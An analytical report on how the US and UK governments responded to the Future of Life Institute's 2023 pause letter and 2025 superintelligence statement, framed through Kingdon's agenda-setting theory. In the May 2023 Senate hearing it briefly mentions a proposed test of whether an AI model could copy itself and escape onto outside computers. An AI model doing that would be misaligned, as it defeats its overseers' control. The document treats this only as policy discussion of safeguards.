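# How governments responded to the 2023 AI pause letter and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence

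## What did the two documents ask for?

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2023 it published and gathered signatures for "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (the pause letter), which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025 it did the same for the "Statement on Superintelligence" (the superintelligence statement), which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Neither text had legal force, so legislators and governments could adopt, soften or ignore the demands.

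Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In March 2023 that meant GPT-4, a language model from the company OpenAI; the frontier systems of late 2026 are far stronger. Developers train such a system, rather than programming it line by line, by running huge amounts of data through a network of numbers and adjusting those numbers until the outputs improve. They understand the inner workings of the trained system only poorly. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, reliably and under human control. Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system existed when either document appeared.

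Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and two others. The institute makes research grants and lobbies in Washington, in Brussels and at the United Nations. A Reuters report of 31 March 2023, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, lists the Musk Foundation as a major donor. Some people therefore saw the pause letter as an attempt by Elon Musk to slow down competitors, but Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it.

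### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The institute concluded that developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks. It also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important at some point, and said that point had arrived.

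The 2023 letter asked "all AI labs" to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the date on the letter. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

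Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not explain how verification would work. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and one of the first prominent critics, argued that no moratorium was realistic without government enforcement. If Ng was right, a pause could work only through the letter's fallback, government intervention, which he considered "awful innovation policy".

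The letter was also vague about which systems the pause would cover. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. Elsewhere in the FAQs, it described the demand as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test, since a smaller model with more or better training can be more capable.

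The laboratories were not supposed to sit idle. Together with independent experts they would write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts auditing them, and a system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could go on, and products already on sale could stay there. Meanwhile developers would work with policymakers on at least seven measures:

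- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

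A government could adopt any item on this list without agreeing to a pause. In its answers of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute conceded that such measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would help channel political will towards them. In April it published policy recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause*. Six months after the letter, it was promoting audits, registration of large concentrations of computing power, and licences that developers would receive only after proving their systems safe.

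Sources disagree about when the letter came out. The institute's page gives the date as 22 March 2023, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, marked the first anniversary on that day. The earliest public traces are from a week later, when Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a link to it on an online forum at 04:04 on 29 March, and Kahn reported on it in *Fortune* later that morning. Mila, the research institute that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded, also gives 29 March as the day of signing in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

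The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute released it publicly on 29 March, so official reactions can only date from then. The institute's account of some false signatures probably explains the gap. It said it had circulated the letter under embargo, but people shared it on social media too early, and someone maliciously added names before the institute was ready to publish widely.

Signature counts also vary, because the Future of Life Institute had to check names. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March 2023, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. That day, Akhil (2023) claimed over 30,000 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter, but that figure presumably included unchecked names. A copy the institute made on 5 May 2023 shows 27,565, and the letter's web page showed 31,810 in August 2026.

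The best-known signatories came mostly from universities and the technology industry: Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. A few researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory also signed. Andrew Yang, a 2020 US presidential candidate, was the only signatory near the top of the list known mainly for electoral politics.

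For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories of the 2023 letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of these signatories had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and none of the major AI companies paused. Respondents wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk, but it suggests that many of the experts who signed were using the call for a pause to raise an alarm.

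### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one 30-word sentence beneath a short preamble. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should end only when the idea has "strong public buy-in" and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control.

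The preamble includes the definition of superintelligence given above, notes that many leading companies aim to build it in the coming decade, and lists concerns from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The institute's launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), set a lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks rather than "essentially all". The bills that later took up the idea use other definitions.

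The release date of the 2025 call is more certain than that of the pause letter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 4:01 UTC on 22 October 2025, and the institute's October newsletter gives the same day. The institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025 and its press release page gives 27 March 2026, but both dates must be errors or have been changed later.

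The 2025 statement does not name an addressee. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, took it to be aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Only governments, which had been the fallback in 2023, could deliver the prohibition the signatories wanted, because a company cannot impose one on its rivals. Tegmark told O'Brien that the aim was to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in".

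The 2025 statement included no plan for achieving what it asked for, and its signatories disagreed about how much it would ban. Russell, who signed both documents, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi, who also signed the statement, read it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as barring only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and expected it to leave ordinary AI development alone.

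The policy writer Dean Ball thought the conditions made the proposal worse. He would have kept quiet about a ban that simply said "never", but he could not see how existing research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That answers the complaint that the statement lacked detail, but not Ball's worry about which present-day research would have to stop.

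Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported about 800 signatories at launch. Soon afterwards, thezvi saw 32,214 names. By the end of October, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000 in its text, although its headline said over 65,000. The statement's own page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 for the same statement without explaining the difference, so 71,390 is the safer figure.

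The difference in who signed matters more than the difference in numbers. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Harari, Acemoglu and Mostaque signed both texts. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize in physics, joined them in 2025. So did people from politics, the military, religious life and entertainment:

- From the American right came Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, and the commentator Glenn Beck.
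- Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, signed too, as did Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties.
- The religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti.
- Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry were among the other public figures.

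Current and former politicians also signed. O'Brien mentions several British and European parliamentarians, and thezvi quotes a sitting member of the US Congress, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, among the signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts seven former members of Congress from both parties and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

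The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2025 call. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no remedy. In 2025, Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers. He told O'Brien that he did not expect them to sign, because competition left them feeling unable to stop.

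### The two compared

| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories fail to act | None named |
| Object | Training of the most powerful AI systems | Development of superintelligence |
| Trigger | Any system more powerful than GPT-4 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
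| Duration | At least six months | No end date |
| Exit condition | None stated, though the laboratories should have safety protocols by then | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| Policies attached | Seven governance measures, with further recommendations in April 2023 | None |

The pause requested in the 2023 letter would have applied to a handful of companies immediately and might have ended by the autumn of that year. The ban proposed in 2025 would apply to a system that nobody has built yet, and it could last forever. Unlike the 2025 statement, the 2023 letter also listed milder measures for officials who accepted its diagnosis but not the pause.

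### Safety as an unsolved problem

Both texts rest on the idea that developers cannot yet make the most advanced AI safe, but they treat the difficulty differently. The pause letter explicitly describes a gap in knowledge about systems already in development. It uses the word "aligned" only once, in a list of eight qualities that today's systems ought to have more of. It proposes protocols, audits and research funding as the remedy. By asking for a pause of at least six months, the institute implied that experts could make real progress in that time, though it left room for a longer pause. A reader could conclude that the industry had neglected safety but could catch up.

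The 2025 sentence implies that safety is unsolved, since a ban that ends with scientific consensus makes sense only if there is no consensus now. Hardin and Bengio were more direct in the accompanying release. Hardin wrote that leading experts warn "we do not know how to control superintelligence", and Bengio said that scientists must first work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. There is no timetable for that work.

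The conditions are also stricter than they look. The statement requires consensus that development "will be done" safely, which is a forecast of how companies and states will behave, so consensus that developers *could* build superintelligence safely would not be enough. The prohibition would also stay in place without public support, even if every scientist agreed that the safety problem was solved. The statement does not say who would decide whether either condition had been met.

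## What does research on policy agendas predict for a problem called unsolved?

Both documents warned officials of a danger that experts did not yet know how to remove. Research on agenda setting, the process by which some issues get officials' attention and others don't, gives a reason to expect such a warning to do badly, because officials are more likely to take up a problem when someone offers them a way to act on it. The same finding is a reason to expect that proposing a ban would help, since a government can ban a technology before anyone has solved the engineering problem.

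Most of this research builds on the work of John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport in and around the US federal government, asking which subjects occupied them and why. The book had more than 12,000 citations when *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) reviewed its influence.

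### Three streams and a window

Kingdon wanted to explain why officials take up an idea after ignoring it for years. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently, in what he called streams, and that major change becomes likely when someone joins the three. In his account, officials rarely start with a problem, compare the options and pick the best.

The main distinction in the problem stream is between a condition and a problem. People put up with many conditions, such as bad weather and untreatable illnesses. One lobbyist told Kingdon that having only four fingers on a hand was a situation, not a problem. A condition becomes a problem when people come to believe that they should do something about it, for example because it violates an important value or because other countries manage better. Officials notice conditions through worsening statistics, feedback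 on existing programmes, and focusing events (sudden incidents, such as a serious accident, that draw official attention). Somebody still has to persuade officials that the condition is a problem. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, call people who do this "problem brokers".

Proposals develop elsewhere, among civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists who specialise in a subject. They circulate, criticise and recombine ideas, and over years get used to some that at first seemed outlandish. Kingdon called this "softening up". His "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time in promoting a proposal, often have it ready long before anyone asks for it and then look for a problem to attach it to.

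The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide. According to Herweg and colleagues, a window can open because a problem gets worse or the politics change, but not because someone makes a new proposal. So neither the pause letter nor the superintelligence statement could have opened a window just by proposing a halt. The signatories could make the danger more visible, or use a window that something else had opened. They also had to be quick, since most windows close before anyone uses them, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out.

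Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A crisis or a change of government can put a subject on the governmental agenda even if nobody has a proposal. A proposal matters much more for the decision agenda, and Kingdon found that a subject's chances of reaching it rise dramatically when a problem, a proposal and political support are combined. A proposal presented together with a problem gives officials who accept the problem a next step. Without one, their attention tends to drift to another subject where there is a decision to make.

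One of Kingdon's own cases shows the parts working together. In the late 1960s the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, was rising fast, and officials in the Nixon administration saw medical costs as a serious problem. In 1970 Paul Ellwood, a doctor who ran a health policy group in Minneapolis, met some of them and suggested prepaid group practice, in which members pay a fixed sum and a group of doctors provides whatever care they need. The doctors therefore gain by keeping people healthy and lose by ordering needless treatment. Kaiser Permanente, a health plan on the West Coast, had worked that way for decades. Ellwood gave the idea a new name, the "health maintenance organization", and brought it to people who were looking for a way to contain costs.

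The idea also suited a Republican administration, which could present it as private competition, in contrast to the national health insurance that leading Democrats wanted. Nixon endorsed it in 1971, and in 1973 Congress passed a law to subsidise such organisations. American health spending kept rising afterwards. The proposal got onto the agenda because it gave officials a plausible response to the problem, which is easier to find than a solution.

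### Which proposals survive

Kingdon noticed that most proposals die among the specialists, before any politician considers them. The ones that last tend to do well on five tests:

- technical feasibility, which includes whether officials could actually administer the policy
- fit with the values of the specialists in the field
- tolerable cost
- acquiescence from the public
- a reasonable chance that elected politicians will be receptive

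Herweg and colleagues treat these criteria as improving a proposal's odds, so a proposal that fails one may still succeed. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 4*, a guide for people who prepare health policy, goes further and warns that a problem is "very unlikely to reach a decision agenda" if nobody has defined it in a way that fits options people regard as viable.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had made a stronger version of this point in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979). He held that a difficulty is not a problem at all unless something can be done about it, whereas Kingdon says only that a proposal helps a problem rise. Wildavsky's example was his own wish to go to Mars, which no amount of analysis could turn from a longing into a problem until he had some means of getting there.

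If Wildavsky is right, telling officials that nobody knows how to control superintelligence encourages them to treat the problem as a condition they can't change, like the weather. But even if researchers have no way to make superintelligence safe, legislators could still stop companies from building it, or at least try. A legal ban on developing it would shift Kingdon's feasibility test from engineering to law. Officials would have to judge whether a government can define superintelligence, detect work on it and stop that work, rather than whether anyone can align it. That may also be hard, but governments deal with questions of this kind all the time.

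A ban looks weaker on the tests of values and political reception. Many officials who deal with AI also want a strong AI industry, and hardly any had spent years getting used to the idea of forbidding part of it. In Kingdon's account, a proposal without that slow preparation should usually fail. Cairney and Jones compare his theory with a rival one by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that policy sometimes changes abruptly, with little preparation, when an issue moves to an institution less committed to existing policy. A parliament with no AI regulator and no AI law to defend might be such an institution.

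### How good is the evidence?

Researchers have applied Kingdon's model to hundreds of cases, but few of those studies test it. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 articles, taken mainly from a list by Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the model's leading proponents, so the sample should show the research at its best. Twenty of the articles covered national policy, including ten on the United States, and 13 covered states, regions or cities. Some articles failed to meet the reviewers' lower standard, which was to show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts before applying them. Only a small number met the higher standard by also connecting their findings with wider theories of policy.

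A larger survey that Jones led found the same weakness. Among 1,933 works that had cited Kingdon's model since 2000, it identified 311 that applied the model. Jones's team judged that most of those used it superficially. Cairney and Jones think this is because the model is so easy to apply. A researcher can read a chapter or two of Kingdon and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a falsifiable hypothesis. Cairney (2018) wrote in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that the model's success rested on "shaky foundations".

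The choice of cases matters as much as the lack of hypotheses. *Analysis of the policymaking process in Burkina Faso's health sector*, for instance, uses the three streams to explain how the country created two support units for its health system. Studies of successes like this one can show that a proposal was available when officials acted, but they cannot show that problems without proposals fail more often, because they leave out the failures. A problem's rise on the agenda could also be what leads to proposals, since specialists have more reason to write them for problems that are already rising.

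Experiments avoid these difficulties, and one concerned AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email offered a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank. They registered the design in advance and counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the linked material, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. In their summary for The Living Library, they report that stories, such as one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, raised engagement by 30 percent over the background email. Expert information did about equally well.

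That is good evidence that a message from outside can get legislators to look at AI policy. But clicks don't show how legislators would vote, and the emails did not vary whether they presented the problem as having a solution. Attention and support also don't always go together. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories meant to promote an early childcare policy can reduce state legislators' support for it.

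Researchers could directly test whether officials neglect problems framed as unsolvable. They could send legislators the same account of a danger, tell half of them that a remedy exists and the other half that none does, and compare the responses. Such an experiment would be easy to design, but none on officials seems to have been published. The direct evidence is therefore very thin, consisting mostly of Kingdon's interviews, Wildavsky's reasoning and case studies that researchers picked after the event.

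There are exceptions, because officials who cannot solve a problem can still spend money on it, study it or regulate parts of it. In 1971, Congress passed the National Cancer Act and greatly expanded research funding, although nobody had a general cure for cancer. Sometimes officials act mainly because they must be seen to act. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* describes how policymakers twice in a row responded quickly during the pandemic with solutions that did not resolve the problem. Governments can also keep recognizing a problem in legislation after they stop considering the solutions experts thought necessary, as *Planning to fail* describes in climate policy.

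### Three predictions

These arguments lead to three different expectations about how officials would respond to the documents. The drastic proposal was a moratorium (a temporary halt) in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. Below, "ban" refers to both.

Wildavsky's argument suggests that governments would neglect the problem. Officials who hear that nobody can make the most advanced AI safe would see nothing useful they can do, and would treat the danger as a condition rather than a problem to solve. Proposing a ban would not change this, because they would not regard a ban as a real option either.

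The attachment prediction follows from Kingdon's point about packages. The ban supplies the missing proposal, so officials who accept the problem would also take up the ban, and both would move up the agenda together.

Under substitution, officials accept the problem and feel pressure to respond, but they consider the ban infeasible, contrary to their values or short of political support. They adopt a milder policy instead, such as testing or disclosure. Kingdon's model allows for this because specialists usually have several proposals in circulation, and any of them can be advanced when a policy window opens.

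| Prediction | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Officials rarely mention the problem of controlling advanced AI, and propose neither a ban nor anything milder in response to it | Repeated debates, bills or policies that address the control problem |
| Attachment | Officials who raise the control problem also propose a ban, and both advance through the same institutions | The problem advances while the ban stays behind, or officials reject the ban outright |
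| Substitution | Officials accept the control problem, decline the ban, and adopt testing, disclosure, research or similar measures as their answer to it | Officials adopt nothing, or adopt measures for unrelated reasons |

Herweg and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from ambiguity, where people look at the same facts and see different issues. AI is ambiguous in this sense. One minister may see it as a matter of jobs, another as a contest with China, and a third as a technology that its makers cannot control. Only the third is the problem in the superintelligence statement, and it is also central to the pause letter. Even a strict law on faked images or copyright would be little evidence for or against any of the three predictions, because it would address a different problem.

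These outcomes can also coexist in the same country. One legislator might introduce a ban (attachment) while the government funds testing (substitution) and most other legislators ignore the subject (neglect). The predictions therefore have to be checked separately for each institution.

### Steps of uptake

To compare responses across countries, it helps to have a common yardstick. An idea can advance through six steps of uptake:

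1. Officials or legislators mention it on the record.
2. They debate it.
3. Someone puts it into a bill or motion.
4. A committee or chamber passes it.
5. A government adopts it as policy.
6. It is in force as law or treaty.

The problem, the ban and any substitute measure each have a separate place on this scale. The record would look like substitution if officials had debated the control problem and put testing into law but done no more than mention a ban. It would look more like attachment if a bill to ban superintelligence had advanced as far as any other response to the problem.

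These steps do not always happen in order. Bills in the US Congress and motions in the British Parliament can be introduced but never debated. A president can adopt a policy by executive order without a bill, and a country may sign a treaty before its legislature discusses the subject. A later step usually takes more support than an earlier one, but a bill with a single sponsor can show less support than a long debate with many speakers, so the number of people involved also matters.

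Getting a proposal onto the agenda also takes different work from getting it adopted. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats the two separately and asks why some policies that reach the agenda never pass. Kingdon's original model covers only how issues reach the agenda. Herweg and colleagues describe an extended version in which reaching the agenda opens a "decision window", when a politician in a leading position has to assemble a majority, often by offering concessions or package deals. A proposed ban could become a testing requirement at that stage.

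A proposal's failure to become law is weak evidence by itself, because only a few in every hundred bills in the US Congress become law, whatever their subject. How far the ban advanced compared with milder answers to the same problem is stronger evidence.

### Why the two cases are imperfect tests

Substitution is hard to recognise in responses to the pause letter, because the letter called for regulation as well as a pause. A government that introduced audits in 2023 might have been avoiding the pause or doing what another part of the letter requested. Substitution is easier to recognise in responses to the superintelligence statement, which called only for a prohibition.

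Government inaction after the pause letter is also hard to interpret because the letter appealed to the AI laboratories first. Officials who did nothing in the spring of 2023 may have been waiting to see what the companies would do. On the record, that would look like neglect, but it would not be the kind that Wildavsky's argument predicts. Silence is even harder to interpret in an autocracy. Herweg and colleagues think that Kingdon's model can work there, but they note that a government that controls the media can more easily deny that a problem exists.

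There are also only two cases, and they differ in many ways. Between March 2023 and October 2025 the technology advanced enormously, the White House and the British government changed hands, and the range of signatories widened. Any of these changes could explain any difference in how officials responded. The cases are not independent either, since the pause letter may have made people more receptive to the later call. Governments have also had less time to act on the superintelligence statement, which was a little over 13 months old by early December 2026, when the pause letter was more than three and a half years old. Studying many legislatures adds observations, but those are not independent either, because officials in one capital watch what officials in others are doing.

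Neither case can be properly compared with a problem that experts describe as solvable. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 allows a different comparison because it proposed no remedy. If proposing a ban helps a problem get onto the government's agenda, that statement should have drawn less attention from officials than the pause letter. But it appeared only two months after the letter, and Bengio and Russell signed both, so an official who spoke about the risks of AI that summer could have been reacting to either one.

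## How did governments answer the pause letter, and what did they adopt instead?

In the spring of 2023, the White House gave no direct answer to the call for a pause, the British government replied that the letter was not aimed at any government, and the European Parliament's negotiators on AI rejected a moratorium. By August 2024, however, the United States had ordered developers of the largest models to report on them, Britain had a public institute testing the most powerful models, and the European Union had a law imposing special duties on the companies that make them.

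### Washington's first reactions

Members of Congress began responding on 29 March, the day the letter became public. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the leading Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, objected in Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems* that a pause could leave the United States six months to a year behind unless China proved that it was stopping too. He thought the signatories were "really bright people", but wanted to know what they hoped to accomplish in six months and doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on America's rivals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued much the same.

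Two senators were more sympathetic. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, said the country should be cautious when leading technologists were warning of danger. JD Vance, an Ohio Republican who became vice president in 2025, was inclined to agree with Musk and Wozniak that caution was needed, because they knew the industry. But neither asked Congress to impose a pause. Bennet told Fox News that technology companies should police themselves for now, perhaps with a federal agency later, and Vance thought it was "way too early" to say what Congress should do.

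The White House took a day longer to respond. Its press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, at first referred Fox News to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later. On 30 March a reporter at her daily briefing asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022. She had nothing to announce, and referred five times to a "comprehensive process".

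The same reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The expert wanted an indefinite pause and predicted that everyone on Earth would die without one. The transcript records laughter. Jean-Pierre said that the administration had seen the letter, understood the concerns and took the subject very seriously, then thanked the reporter "for the drama" and moved on.

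Her answer did not deal with the main risk described in the letter. The Blueprint is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation when software makes decisions about them. It has a principle on safe and effective systems but nothing about what to do if developers lose control of a very capable one.

### Two Senate hearings

Rounds, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, raised the pause again on 19 April. In the *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told three witnesses that the greater risk was to take a break while "near-peer competitors", meaning mainly China, leapt ahead. He asked whether it was possible to expect other countries to stop, and what would happen if the United States slowed down alone.

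Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works extensively for the Pentagon, thought a verifiable international pause would be close to impossible to get, and could not see how democracies would use the time. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days". Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, called a pause impracticable and expected it to make America lose its leadership on ethics and norms as well as on technology. Their agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general thought, because the hearing was about military uses of AI, two of the three witnesses came from defence contractors, and nobody on the panel spoke for the letter.

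Later in the hearing, Matheny did say that the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity, so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. This differs from the letter's argument because it would apply even to a model that its makers fully controlled.

Instead of a pause, Matheny wanted a licensing regime for powerful models. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The subcommittee's chairman, Joe Manchin, asked all three witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days.

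The better-known hearing took place on 16 May, when a Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who had signed the pause letter. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), nobody mentioned the letter until near the end of the almost three-hour hearing.

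The danger behind the letter came up much earlier. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read aloud Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. Blumenthal had taken a warning about extinction as one about unemployment, which is a good example of what Herweg and colleagues mean by ambiguity.

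Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, deliberately or not, to kill everyone, and asked each of them for two or three rules. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Marcus proposed a safety review like that for new drugs, an agency with the power to recall products, and more money for safety research. Montgomery wanted transparency and rules for the riskiest uses. None of them proposed a pause, although Kennedy had described the kind of catastrophe that the letter was about.

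Senators liked the idea of licensing. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared powerful AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence, and wanted an agency that could revoke licences. Altman agreed. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models such a law should cover, Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computation that went into a model, though he would prefer a test of what it could do.

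Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether the signatories had been right to call for "a 6-month moratorium on any further AI development". Marcus corrected him, saying that the letter covered only systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4, and supported other research. But Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and was not sure that work on such a system needed to stop. He instead wanted a moratorium on deployment, under which companies would not release a system to something like 100 million people until they had made a good case that it was safe.

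Altman told Hawley that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. By his account, a pause of the minimum length would have disrupted OpenAI's plans little. He objected that a "calendar-clock pause" had no obvious next step, since after six months the laboratories would have to decide whether to pause for another six. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet before training. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, but said it had not seen that yet.

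Montgomery thought companies should use the time to prioritise ethics rather than pause. Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety protocols, as the letter had argued. This was the closest any senator came to defending the letter. Montgomery was not sure how practical a pause would be. Hawley then turned to his own idea, a federal law that would let people sue AI companies for harm.

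Blumenthal told the witnesses that the rest of the world would not wait. He favoured safeguards but would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". Marcus, the only signatory on either panel, gave up the letter's main demand. He replied that he was not arguing for any sort of pause, only for a distinction between research and release on a massive scale. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said "There will be no pause," because no body existed that could enforce one. Marcus agreed that a pause was not realistic, and said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were and to encourage work on trustworthy AI.

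### The British answer

On 30 March a peer and a member of the House of Commons each submitted a written question about the letter, and ministers answered both on 17 April. In HL7071, the peer asked the Foreign Office how ministers planned to seek a six-month halt to work on advanced AI through the United Nations Security Council. The government's reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government", and that the government favoured a collaborative approach with international partners, as set out in its White Paper on AI regulation. Ministers did not mention the Security Council in their answer or say whether they wanted a pause.

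The letter first asked AI laboratories to pause, but it also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. By 17 April 2023, no laboratory had announced a pause.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Scully (2023), a junior minister in the technology department, answered a Commons question asking for the department's response to the letter. He repeated that the letter was not aimed at any government, and noted doubts about some of the signatures and complaints from researchers whose work it cited. He described the government's plans, including a central unit to monitor AI risks, and said they were "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". That was true of some of the letter's seven governance measures, but he did not mention the pause.

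The White Paper also cannot have been a reply to the letter, because the government published it on 29 March, the same day the letter came out. It set out principles such as safety, fairness and accountability for existing regulators to apply without a new AI law.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, soon sounded more cautious. IBTimes UK's *The UK will lead on limiting the dangers of artificial intelligence* took his talk of "guard rails" as a sign that the government might change its approach after the call for a moratorium. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were all building the kind of system covered by the proposed pause. They discussed safety and the right approach to governing AI, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

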